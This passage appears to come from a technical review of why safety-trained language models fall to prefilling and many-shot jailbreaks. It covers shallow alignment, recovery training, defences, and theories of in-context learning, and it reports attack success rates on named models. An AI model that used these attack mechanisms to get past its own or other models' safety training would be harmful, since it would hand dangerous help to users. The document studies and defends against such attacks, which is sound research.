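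Recoveries from harmful openings are probably scarce from the start of training, though for a different reason than later. An untrained model begins many harmful answers but rarely turns back from them, so there are few recoveries for the reward to strengthen. Once refusal is common, the model rarely begins a harmful answer and so has few chances to recover from one.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a version of this result for reward training. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Training adjusts the weights along a gradient, and the part of that gradient that comes from harm at position t is

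the average, over openings the model samples, of Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

The symbol ∇ stands for how the token's log-probability changes as the weights change, and Cov is the covariance between that quantity and the expected harm. The reward provides a training signal at position t only if the model's choice of token there affects how harmful the answer will be. If the first k tokens already determine the expected harm, later choices cannot change it, and the covariance is zero. Young calls k the harm horizon and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to reducing harm. On this account, training for longer on the same objective would not make safety deeper, because a shallow solution already satisfies the objective.

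The proof assumes that the early tokens completely determine the outcome, and in real models they don't. Even with forty harmful tokens prefilled, 43% of the answers in Qi and colleagues' test were not harmful, so later tokens could still change the outcome. In practice, the signal for learning to recover is probably small rather than zero, mainly because the average in Young's formula covers only openings that the model samples, and a well-trained model hardly ever samples those forty tokens.

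Lyu and colleagues derive shallowness for two other training methods, supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They argue that once an answer has begun, the base model can already predict the rest with near certainty, so training on later tokens changes it little. In supervised training, the push that raises a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.05 for a token at 95%.

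Real models are less certain than the proof assumes. When Lyu and colleagues gave the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models 256 harmful requests with both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5. They say this supports a softer version of their assumption. At 0.5, a later token still gets about half the maximum training signal, and because a refusal can run to more than 300 tokens, the total is large. However, that signal teaches the model how to phrase the rest of a refusal, and even a much stronger one would not teach it to abandon a harmful answer. For supervised training, then, the missing examples seem to explain the lack of recovery better than the weak signal does.

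Missing data can't fully explain this behavior in models trained with DPO. The rejected answer in a pair may be a complete harmful answer, so training can include points partway through one. But DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, so a model can make a harmful answer much less likely by lowering the probability of only its first token. Even when training lowers the probability of later tokens, it doesn't directly show the model how to return to a refusal.

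Bach and colleagues propose a more general cause, that learning signals weaken at later positions because models generate text one token at a time. That may contribute, but training can still change later tokens. Qi and colleagues substantially changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's predictions deep into harmful answers by training it further on a dataset that included only 256 harmful requests with suitable recoveries. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies how deep safety training needs to go by modelling text generation as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

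Training aimed at the first few tokens can also change later ones by accident, because a model uses the same weights at every position. Young predicts that these later changes will be unrelated to harm, so deep into a harmful answer, a chat model should differ somewhat from its base model but be no more likely than the base model to return to a refusal. The late divergence of about 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with the first half of this prediction.

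Another experiment by Bach and colleagues raises some doubt about the second half. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside its base model and, at each step, penalized the tokens that the base model favoured more strongly than the chat model did. This exaggerated the differences that training had made and reduced the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. If those differences had nothing to do with harm, exaggerating them should not have helped. But the model started generating at the fifth token, where safety training may still have had a direct effect, so the result is weak evidence about what happens a hundred tokens later. They also found that the tokens the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which fits Young's view better.

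### Continuation supplies the force

The strongest evidence for the pull toward continuation comes from the base models that Qi and colleagues prefilled with refusals. Those models had no safety training, so gaps in its coverage can't explain any difference between the conditions, which varied only in how the answer opened. Here the pull favoured refusal, but Lyu and colleagues' measurements suggest that it works in the other direction too, since the base models became more confident about the next token in both refusals and harmful answers.

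Some evidence also comes from inside chat models. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied an attack similar to prefilling, in which the attacker moves an invitation to continue from inside the user's turn to just after it. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another's. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded more often when they switched off certain heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they called continuation heads.

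They then amplified the heads instead. The attack normally succeeded on 16% of 520 harmful requests. Multiplying the output of three continuation heads by five raised this to 64.2%, while doing the same to three safety heads lowered it to 4.4%. Experiments that change the prompt can also change how well safety training covers it. This one avoids that problem because the researchers altered the balance between continuing and refusing but kept the input the same.

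The result is still weaker than it looks. Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on attack success, so it isn't very surprising that amplifying them had the opposite effect to switching them off. A fivefold increase may also push the model far outside its normal range. The team tested only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and did not test prefilling.

The gap in safety training's coverage is also needed to explain why that training fails to oppose the strong pull toward continuation. In the simple model from the previous section, the outcome depends on A − R, the pull toward answering minus the pull toward refusing. R is large before the answer begins because safety training covered the request. A prefilled opening increases A because an answer is the natural continuation of a sentence of agreement. It also puts the model in a state that safety training barely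 covered, so R falls back toward the base model's tendency to refuse. Because prefilling changes both terms, its success rate alone can't show how much each one contributes.

Prefilling neutral words would partly test whether losing the usual refusal opening is enough to make a model comply. If it is, a neutral opening should work nearly as well as an agreeable one. In Wei and colleagues' tests of prefix injection, a greeting worked much worse than an agreeable phrase. But a model can still write a stock refusal straight after a greeting, so a proper test would need neutral text that runs past the first few tokens, where safety training has its main effect.

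Unlike the gap that Base64 exploits, this gap in safety training concerns the answer rather than the request. The model may still detect harm as it continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers reinsert the assistant-start tokens partway through a harmful answer and measure a chat model's internal states there, the harmfulness is easier to detect the longer the answer is. The model may therefore lack training in what to do after a harmful start, more than in how to recognize one.

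Developers can't simply remove a model's tendency to continue the text so far, because coherent answers depend on it. Safety training relies on it too, since a model that has begun with "I cannot" tends to finish refusing. But developers can train the model on situations that ordinary safety data leave out, such as a harmful answer that has already begun.

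## Does training on recovery from a bad opening remove the weakness?

If prefilling works because safety training never showed the model a harmful answer already under way, training the model to recover from such openings should stop the attack. Researchers have tried this since 2024. It removes most of the weakness when the attacker's opening resembles the training examples, but less when the opening is much longer or comes later in the answer. This supports mismatched generalization as an explanation, but some of the results are hard to explain without the model's tendency to continue the text it is given.

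### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues built a set of 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model saw the request followed directly by the refusal, as in ordinary safety training. The other half, the first k tokens of the harmful answer came in between, with k drawn evenly from 1 to 100. In the paper-boat example, the assistant's turn would begin with the first fold, break off, perhaps in mid-sentence, and decline. Training minimized

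0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log P(original answer | harmless request).

The first term scores only the refusal, so it never trains the model to write the harmful opening. The second term pairs harmless requests with the answers the model gave before this training, which discourages other changes in the model's behaviour.

Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training. Prefilling then succeeded far less often:

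| Harmful tokens prefilled | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training made Llama only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, Llama's answers won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That comparison is weak evidence of how a model handles harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Gemma-2 refused 14.0% of the requests on a test of this kind before recovery training and 12.8% after it, but that the training made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests.

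These results don't show that the recoveries themselves mattered, because training on any extra refusals might have made the model refuse more. Lyu and colleagues tested this by training one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain harmful requests with refusals, and another on the same data with 50 harmful tokens between each request and its refusal. With 25 harmful tokens prefilled, the first copy gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%. Both copies were trained on equally many refusals, with equal weight, so a general increase in refusal can't easily explain the difference. For short openings, prefilling does seem to depend on a gap in safety training.

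### Openings unlike the training examples

The second copy did worse as the openings got longer. Prefilling succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25 harmful tokens, 9.0% with 50, 13.2% with 75 and 20.9% with 100. A gap in training coverage could explain the rise beyond 50 tokens, where the openings were longer than any in training, but not the rise between 25 and 50, where they were getting closer to the training length. A longer run of harmful text probably also makes the model more likely to continue it.

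Lyu and colleagues then moved the harmful text to a random point inside a refusal. The same copy gave harmful answers 18.4% of the time with 25 inserted tokens and 34.3% with 100. Both rates are well above those for harmful text at the start, but far below the 76.6% and 85.8% for the copy trained on plain refusals. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to positions the training had left out.

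The researchers trained a third copy on insertions. For each example, they tried 32 random positions and used the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text. Insertions succeeded against this copy only 2.7% to 5.9% of the time. Ordinary prefilling succeeded 6.5% to 21.2% of the time, about as often as against the copy trained on prefilling. Training at varied positions also protected the start of the answer, while training only at the start left later positions weaker, an asymmetry that a gap in training coverage would produce.

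*Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer openings, taken from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. With 500 tokens prefilled, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four sets. A recovery-trained version refused between 47% and 61%. The test counted only refusals with familiar wording in the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed some. Recovery training made the model refuse much more often after long openings, but still far from reliably.

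The effect of recovery training was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of further training on a common set of harmless instructions, the model's refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Developers and users often adapt open models this way without intending to weaken their safety.

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a remedy that needs no recovery examples. At intervals, the software makes a separate copy of the text so far, adds the tokens that open an assistant turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. With the same 500-token openings, this made the ordinary Gemma-2 model refuse between 79% and 94% of the time, more than recovery training achieved. The model could therefore refuse even with all the harmful text in its context, as long as it was at the position where safety training had taught it to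 begin a refusal. This suggests that the gap in safety training has more to do with where the model learned to refuse than with what it knows. But opening a new turn also weakens the model's tendency to continue the text, because it no longer has to finish the previous sentence.

Most of this evidence comes from Llama-2, a model from 2023 that was already harder to prefill than many later ones. Bach and colleagues tested a different method on newer models. Instead of showing the model recoveries, they built their penalty on tokens that the base model favours into the training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefilling originally succeeded 23.0% of the time. Qi and colleagues' recovery training reduced this to 0.8%, and the new method to 0.5%. On newer models, the new method left more of the weakness in place:

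| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |

Bach and colleagues did not report how well recovery examples would have worked on these three, but the near-perfect results on Llama-2 are probably a poor guide.

Recovery training weakens some other kinds of attack, but not all. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of two attacks that exploit shallow alignment, from 54.9% to 11.3% for changed sampling settings and from 36.5% to 18.4% for optimized strings. But on Gemma-2, according to *Any-Depth Alignment*, an automated attack that rewrites the prompt succeeded 94% of the time after recovery training, compared with 92% before.

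### Recovery in models that reason first

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer, and an attacker can prefill the reasoning instead of the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach such models to recover, in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. A model that usually refuses seldom produces a bad opening, so they supplied them. For half of the safety prompts, the model had to continue from flawed reasoning, up to 500 words long in the main version. Harmful requests came with reasoning from a less safe model, and harmless requests with reasoning from an overcautious one. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon the flawed reasoning to score well.

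An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 originally gave safe answers to 45% of harmful requests with prefilled reasoning. The same reinforcement learning without flawed openings raised this to 79%, and the full method, which includes them, raised it to 99%. Training without flawed openings therefore produced much of the improvement, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' experiment it left prefilling highly effective. This may be because the 8-billion-parameter model started with little safety training, so it had more to gain from any kind.

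Other comparisons suggest that the model learned to recover rather than just getting used to prefilled reasoning. The flawed reasoning in the test came from a model that Peng and colleagues had not used in training. A version they trained on safe prefilled reasoning did worse than the version trained with no prefilling, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the opening. Prefilling every harmful request was also worse than prefilling half, because it gave the model no practice at starting safely by itself.

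A further test increased the pressure by reinserting the same flawed reasoning after the model had answered. By the third round, the share of safe answers had fallen from 79.2% to 69.7% for the model trained without flawed openings, but only from 98.7% to 97.4% for the one trained with them. The second model's share would probably have fallen further if the tendency to continue a flawed opening could always overcome a fixed amount of training, though three rounds is a modest test.

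The method also reduced unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model scored 92% for helpfulness, compared with 78% after the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. Some of the flawed openings were overcautious, so the model had also practiced recovering from those to give a helpful answer.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues later found, in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), that the recovery often comes late. They judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, and measured how often the reasoning contained at least one sentence that recognised the harm and turned away from it. In an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3, Peng and colleagues' method raised the share of safe final answers under prefilling from 87.9% to 99.4%, but the share of reasoning with such a sentence rose only from 53.4%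 to 57.8%. In a larger model, the share of reasoning with such a sentence rose from 32.9% to 70.9%. Reasoning can also be harmless without such a sentence. A broader test allowed for this, and after the training it still judged only one of the two parts safe in 29% of the Qwen3-based model's responses.

Zhou and colleagues then rewarded the reasoning as well, giving higher rewards for recognising the harm earlier. In the Qwen3-based model, this raised the share of reasoning that recognised the harm and turned away from it to 75.1%, while the share of safe final answers fell slightly to 97.4%. Training improved the part of the output that the reward covered, much as ordinary safety training mainly improves the opening of an answer. Unsafe reasoning matters even when the final answer is safe, because anyone running an open model can read the reasoning, and harmful instructions are just as usable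 there as in the answer.

### Prefilling across released models

Developers seldom publish their safety data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a released model has had recovery training. But they can test whether the weakness remains. In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI published the largest such test, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. It covers 50 open-weight models and settings, 23 kinds of opening and 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two automated judges scored each response, and the main results count a response as harmful only if both gave it a high score.

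The researchers made five versions of each kind of opening, for a total of 115 attempts per request. Their broadest measure counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. By this measure, prefilling broke nearly every request on nearly every model. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next was unusually resistant, but prefilling still broke 75% of requests on it.

Counting a request as broken if any of 115 attempts succeeds raises the success rate a great deal. Even if each attempt had only an independent 2% chance of success, about 90% of requests would be broken (1 − 0.98¹¹⁵). The measure suits a patient attacker who can run a model as often as they like, but it doesn't show that a typical prefill usually works.

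For comparison, the team also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of requests at least once, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Most of the Llama 3 and 4 models also often gave harmful responses without a prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently, so the effect of prefilling is clearer in their results.

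Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were less robust. This contrasts with the studies described earlier, in which safety training worked better on larger models. One possible reason is that the safety training of the models tested here included too few recoveries for larger models to benefit more than smaller ones. But when almost every model scores close to 100%, the measure can't detect moderate differences between sizes. Some reasoning models resisted more than others, depending on which part of the output the researchers had fixed.

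The most informative comparison is between openings that agree to help in general terms and openings that also name the request. Averaged over six recent models, with five tries at each request, the general openings succeeded 19.6% of the time and the specific ones 47.1%. The models often avoided giving a harmful answer even after they had apparently agreed to help. If safety lay only in the first few tokens, the two kinds of opening should work about equally well, because both replace the usual refusal.

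One explanation is competing objectives. After a general offer of help, a speaker can still add a condition or suggest something else, but after an opening that names the harmful task, the natural next step is to give instructions for it. Another explanation is mismatched generalization. Developers may have trained models to recover from stock phrases of agreement, which are few and well known, whereas specific openings differ with every request. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what was in the safety data and compare openings of the same length, since specific ones tend to be longer.

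Some of the 23 kinds of opening reversed the text, broke it up with punctuation or scattered emojis through it. These garbled openings also take the place of the start of a refusal, and safety training has probably covered them even less than ordinary agreement, yet they seldom worked. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not enough and that the pull toward continuation is necessary too, since garbled text gives the model no clear thread to continue. However, these openings also made the Qwen3-Next models worse at mathematics, so some of the failures may be poor answers instead of refusals.

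### Turning back without new training

A model could in principle resist by recognising that it did not write the opening. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, involving the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed inserted text in only 9% to 35% of cases when asked. Placing examples in the prompt can have a larger effect.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, compared two kinds of in-context example. The assistant either refused a harmful request immediately or began to agree and then refused after a word such as "however". With six tokens prefilled, the rate of harmful answers from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, fell from 92.1% to 91.2% with the immediate refusals and to 16.0% with the delayed ones. For Falcon-11B, it fell from 91.5% to 70.2% and 0.2% respectively. These figures are rough because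 they come from a keyword search for refusals, but a model acting as judge gave similar results for both models.

The examples did not change the models' weights, so they could not have filled a gap in safety training. The models could already recover from a bad opening if the prompt made recovery a likely continuation. Here, the models' tendency to continue the text made them safer, because they copied a pattern in which refusal follows agreement. Xue and colleagues also compared Vicuna-13B with a version that lacked safety training, and found that safety training did not help against prefilling, with or without these examples.

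The defence barely helped Mistral-7B, lowering the attack's success rate only from 92.5% to 83.7%, and on a broader set of harmful requests it left Vicuna-7B's rate at about 76%. It also made most of the models, regardless of size, refuse harmless requests more often. The examples had taught them to follow agreement with a refusal, but not to do so only when the request was harmful.

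## Why does a long run of harmful examples overcome refusal?

In Xue and colleagues' defence, examples in the prompt taught models to abandon a response that had begun badly. A many-shot attack, which Anil and colleagues call a special case of in-context learning, also relies on models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but uses it to elicit harmful answers.

### How success grows with the number of examples

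Anil and colleagues tried the attack in three settings. The first used requests for prohibited help, such as help with weapons or disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the questions were harmless, but the examples showed an assistant insulting the user. They report that on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, the attack failed with 5 examples and succeeded consistently with 256.

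The detailed figures are less tidy. The rate of insulting answers passed 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256. Prohibited requests took far more examples:

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

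The rates were still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the psychopathic answer almost every time. Those answers are a single word, though, so this is weak evidence about how models respond to requests for dangerous instructions.

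Many newer models show the same trend. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that success rose steadily with the number of harmful examples on seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. But Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused nearly as often with 128 examples as with 4. They suspect that OpenAI trained it against this attack.

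### The power law

Besides success rates, Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer to the final question, averaged over many questions. It followed a power law:

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of examples. K is the level that the NLL approaches as examples accumulate. C is how far above that level it stands with one example. The exponent α sets how quickly the gap closes. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the gap.

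Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one example the NLL is 8, a probability of about 0.03%. With 16 examples it is 2, or about 14%, and with 256 it is 0.5, or about 61%. If K were 0.7 instead, the probability would approach 50% but never pass it. When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. Changing C moves the line up or down, and changing α changes its slope.

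The formula gives an infinite NLL when there are no examples. Anil and colleagues found that a version with one more parameter, which stays finite in that case, also fitted well.

For long answers, the NLL measures more than willingness to help, because it is summed over every token of one particular answer. For the prohibited requests it stayed in the hundreds, so that exact answer remained almost impossible even with 64 examples, although Claude 2.0 then gave some harmful answer to roughly a third of the requests in most categories. One model wrote all the example answers and the answer being scored, so part of the fall in NLL probably comes from Claude picking up that model's style, and would occur even if Claude's tendency to refuse never changed. This matters much less for the one-word personality answers, whose NLL also followed a power law.

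### A general ability that works against safety

Anil and colleagues found the same form of law on six harmless tasks, which tested skills such as logic, trivia and common sense. They ran these tasks on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, so gaps in safety training can't explain the curve. The simplest reading is that many-shot attacks are a case of competing objectives, because they draw on a general ability to learn from examples, and this ability works against refusal.

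Two further results fit this reading. Anil and colleagues added an agreeable opening to every example answer and to the start of the final one, a standard way of exploiting competing objectives. This raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length they tested. They also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones needed fewer examples and had larger exponents, meaning that each added example had more effect. If the attack is in-context learning, it should get stronger as models get better at in-context learning.

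However, larger models learn faster in context on some tasks but not others. On two ordinary benchmarks, one about common misconceptions and one about school mathematics, models in an older family learned from examples at the same rate whatever their size and differed only in their starting level. A shared curve is also only modest evidence of a shared mechanism, because different processes can produce similar curves.

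### What unfamiliar labels add

The best evidence for mismatched generalization in this attack is that it became somewhat stronger when Anil and colleagues relabelled the speakers. Relabelling changed the power law's C but hardly changed α. The researchers tentatively suggest that the relabelled transcripts lay outside the safety data. If so, safety training would make the model more resistant at first to familiar-looking transcripts, but the model would learn from the examples at the same speed with either kind.

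This is a reasonable guess, but the test used the insult setting, where the questions are harmless. It therefore couldn't show whether a safety-trained model fails to recognise harmful requests. At most, the result shows that politeness training carries over imperfectly to unusual layouts.

Another of their experiments slightly weakens this guess. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states at user labels and at assistant labels over 1,000 conversations to get a direction that separates the two roles. Then they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the states at these words shifted to match the roles they stood for, even when the conversation began with the assistant's turn. If unfamiliar labels helped the attack only by hiding the assistant's role, the advantage should fade after those first few exchanges.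 It might persist for other reasons, since one direction captures only part of what a model represents about a speaker.

### What do the examples teach?

A model that reads a hundred harmful answers might learn to answer questions on that topic, to answer harmful questions in general, or just to be agreeable.

Anil and colleagues tested whether the examples must match the topic of the final question. When that question was about deception, examples only about discrimination did not overcome refusal, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. For most other categories, mixed examples worked less well than matched ones, but success still rose as the researchers added more.

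How broadly a model generalizes from the examples seems to depend on how varied they are. If the paper-boat request follows a hundred examples that all explain how to fold hats, the examples are consistent with an assistant that explains only hats. If they cover hats, knots, card tricks and kites, such narrow rules no longer fit, and the natural rule becomes "this assistant explains whatever people ask".

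The narrow examples also serve as a control for length and strangeness. A long transcript about discrimination is probably about as unlike ordinary safety data as a long transcript on mixed topics, and it uses a similar amount of context. If length or strangeness were enough, both should have worked. Kim and colleagues found that random filler can get past safety training, so length does sometimes matter, but it can't explain why only the mixed-topic examples worked.

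Alternatively, the mixed examples may have worked on deception because some of them closely resembled it. Judging by the samples that Anil and colleagues published, the discrimination answers are short essays, while the answers in the other categories are numbered instructions. But the pattern held for most categories they tested, so resemblance is less likely to be the full explanation.

Dai and Patel tested whether models learn from the examples only that the assistant complies. They mixed examples of harmful and harmless requests, all with helpful answers, and then put 1,404 harmful requests to four open models. If the models learned only to comply, the two kinds of example should be interchangeable, but they weren't in any of the four. With the total number of examples fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B complied more often as the share of harmful examples grew.

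Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones, which made Llama and Gemma comply less often with the harmful request. The added examples had no clear effect on OLMo and raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance very slightly. Dai and Patel think that harmless examples make Llama and Gemma act more like the helpful, harmless assistant they were trained to be. Harmless examples did make an earlier version of OLMo, from before preference training, more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect of the same transcript therefore depends on how the model was trained.

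They also began every example answer with a fixed phrase, to see whether models would copy it. Llama used the neutral phrase "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals, so at least some models can evidently copy the form of the examples without adopting their behaviour. Gemma, by contrast, almost never copied an agreeable phrase when it refused, but did so in about half of its compliant answers.

### Who is speaking?

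How in-context learning works inside a model is still an open research question, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes. One account treats the model as guessing what kind of speaker it is imitating. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before it reads anything, the bad component has a small weight p. Reading the prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

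odds of the bad component = p / (1 − p) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Each r is how many times more likely the bad component is to produce that example than the good one is. Suppose p is one in a million and every r is 2. After 10 examples, the bad component's weight is still only about 0.1%, but it then rises quickly, to about 51% after 20 examples and 99.9% after 30.

Taking logarithms turns this into the simple model introduced earlier, in which the log odds of a harmful answer are A − R. On this account, A is the combined evidence from the examples in the transcript, and R is the bad component's initial improbability, which safety training sets.

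Wolf and colleagues prove that, if the two components are distinct enough, some prompt will always bring out the bad one, however small its weight, so long as it isn't zero. The prompt needs at most about

(1/β) × (log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, where β is the least evidence that a sentence provides on average and ε is how closely the model must match the bad component's behaviour. Because p enters through a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

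Any distribution can be split into two parts mathematically, but the theory also assumes that a trained model contains a part that is consistently bad and easy to tell apart from the rest. Nobody knows how to extract such a part, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, trained to show undesirable personality traits, as a stand-in. The original model lost its good behaviour after reading roughly three sentences written by the copy, as their estimates predicted. This result is encouraging for the theory, but the test used statements about personality rather than dangerous requests.

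This two-part mixture doesn't naturally give a power law. Once the bad component dominates, the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor with each example, much faster than a power law would predict. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a more flexible Bayesian formula and compared it with three others, including Anil and colleagues' power law, on seven Llama and Gemma models. Average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168 on a normalized scale, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163 and the power law at 0.168. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models behave consistently with Bayesian inference, but that their results don't prove that models perform it. Curve-fitting alone is unlikely to settle whether they do.

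### Copying and averaging

Another account starts with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. This explains how a model continues a repeated sequence, but it doesn't directly explain a many-shot attack. The answer to the final question appears nowhere in the prompt, so something more abstract than a token has to carry over from the examples.

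Anil and colleagues proposed a toy model of how this might work, in which early layers gather information about each example at its last token. One attention head then averages over those tokens with equal weight, and later layers use the average and the final question to produce an answer. If the examples are chosen randomly, the average becomes more stable as the number of examples, n, grows. Its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the effect of that error on the expected success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which gives a power law with an exponent of 1. They note that the same exponent can also arise because attention heads usually give some weight to the token that starts the text, and that token's share falls as examples accumulate.

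This mechanism is useful as a concrete example of how a power law can arise, but it always produces the same exponent, and the measured exponents varied with model size. The researchers left testing these mechanisms to later work. Dai and Patel cite a separate study that linked the influence of misleading examples to attention heads that copy from them, which is more direct evidence that copying plays some part. Dai and Patel's own result with Llama, which copied the phrase and still refused, suggests that copying alone isn't enough.

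The averaging and Bayesian accounts could both be true. A model could use attention heads to pool evidence from the examples and so make a Bayesian-looking guess about the speaker.

### Fine-tuning without changing the weights

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reading harmful examples affects a model much as training on them would, an effect it calls implicit fine-tuning. The weights don't change, but the model's internal states shift as if the weights had.

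The researchers first recorded the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of a harmful request, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before it. They plotted these states along the two directions in which ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most. With one example, the request's states lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved closer to those of harmless prompts with each increase in the number of examples, and with 16 they lay entirely on the harmless side.

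This clear finding suggests that the examples' effects accumulate. But any account in which evidence builds up would predict some drift like this. A model might show the same drift if it assigned a rising probability to the hypothesis that it was imitating a reckless speaker.

The argument for fine-tuning in particular is mathematical. Write Z(x) for the internal state at the request x, and Lᵢ for the training loss on harmful example i, which is low when the model would give that example's harmful answer. Chen and colleagues derive the shift in Z(x) caused by N examples as approximately

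−(η/N) × the sum over i of ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ,

where ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change and η is the size of the training step. In words, the state moves in the direction that a step of training on the examples would have moved it.

The derivation proves less than the paper claims. It defines the shifted state as the state after a training step, then works out what a small step would do. This assumes what needs to be shown, that reading the examples has the effect of such a step. The paper supports the assumption with an earlier result that rewrites the effect of context as a series of small changes to the weights of one kind of layer. That result doesn't by itself establish that the changes go in the same direction as those from training on harmful answers.

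The formula is also a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small shifts. A shift that moves a request from one side of the map to the other and turns refusal into compliance may not be small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of the architecture and how each model was aligned.

The factor 1/N is also a problem because it turns the sum into an average. If the examples all push in about the same direction, 16 of them move the state no further than one does, unless η grows with N. The equation therefore doesn't explain why the attack gets stronger with more examples, which was the paper's aim. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its internal states move in the same direction.

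In their simplest forms, all three accounts wrongly imply that the order of the examples doesn't matter, because multiplying likelihood ratios, averaging over examples and adding up gradients each give the same result in any order. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in different orders and found that the harmful ones raised compliance most when they came last, just before the request. Compliance was then about 35 percentage points higher in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo than when the harmful examples came first. Putting them in the middle raised compliance no more than putting them at the start, so the effect depended on whether any were near the request. Each account could be repaired by giving recent examples more weight, but none predicted that this would be necessary.

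### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues based a defence on their account. If harmful examples act like harmful training, a safe example should act like corrective training. They therefore add one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's real request and just before the model answers.

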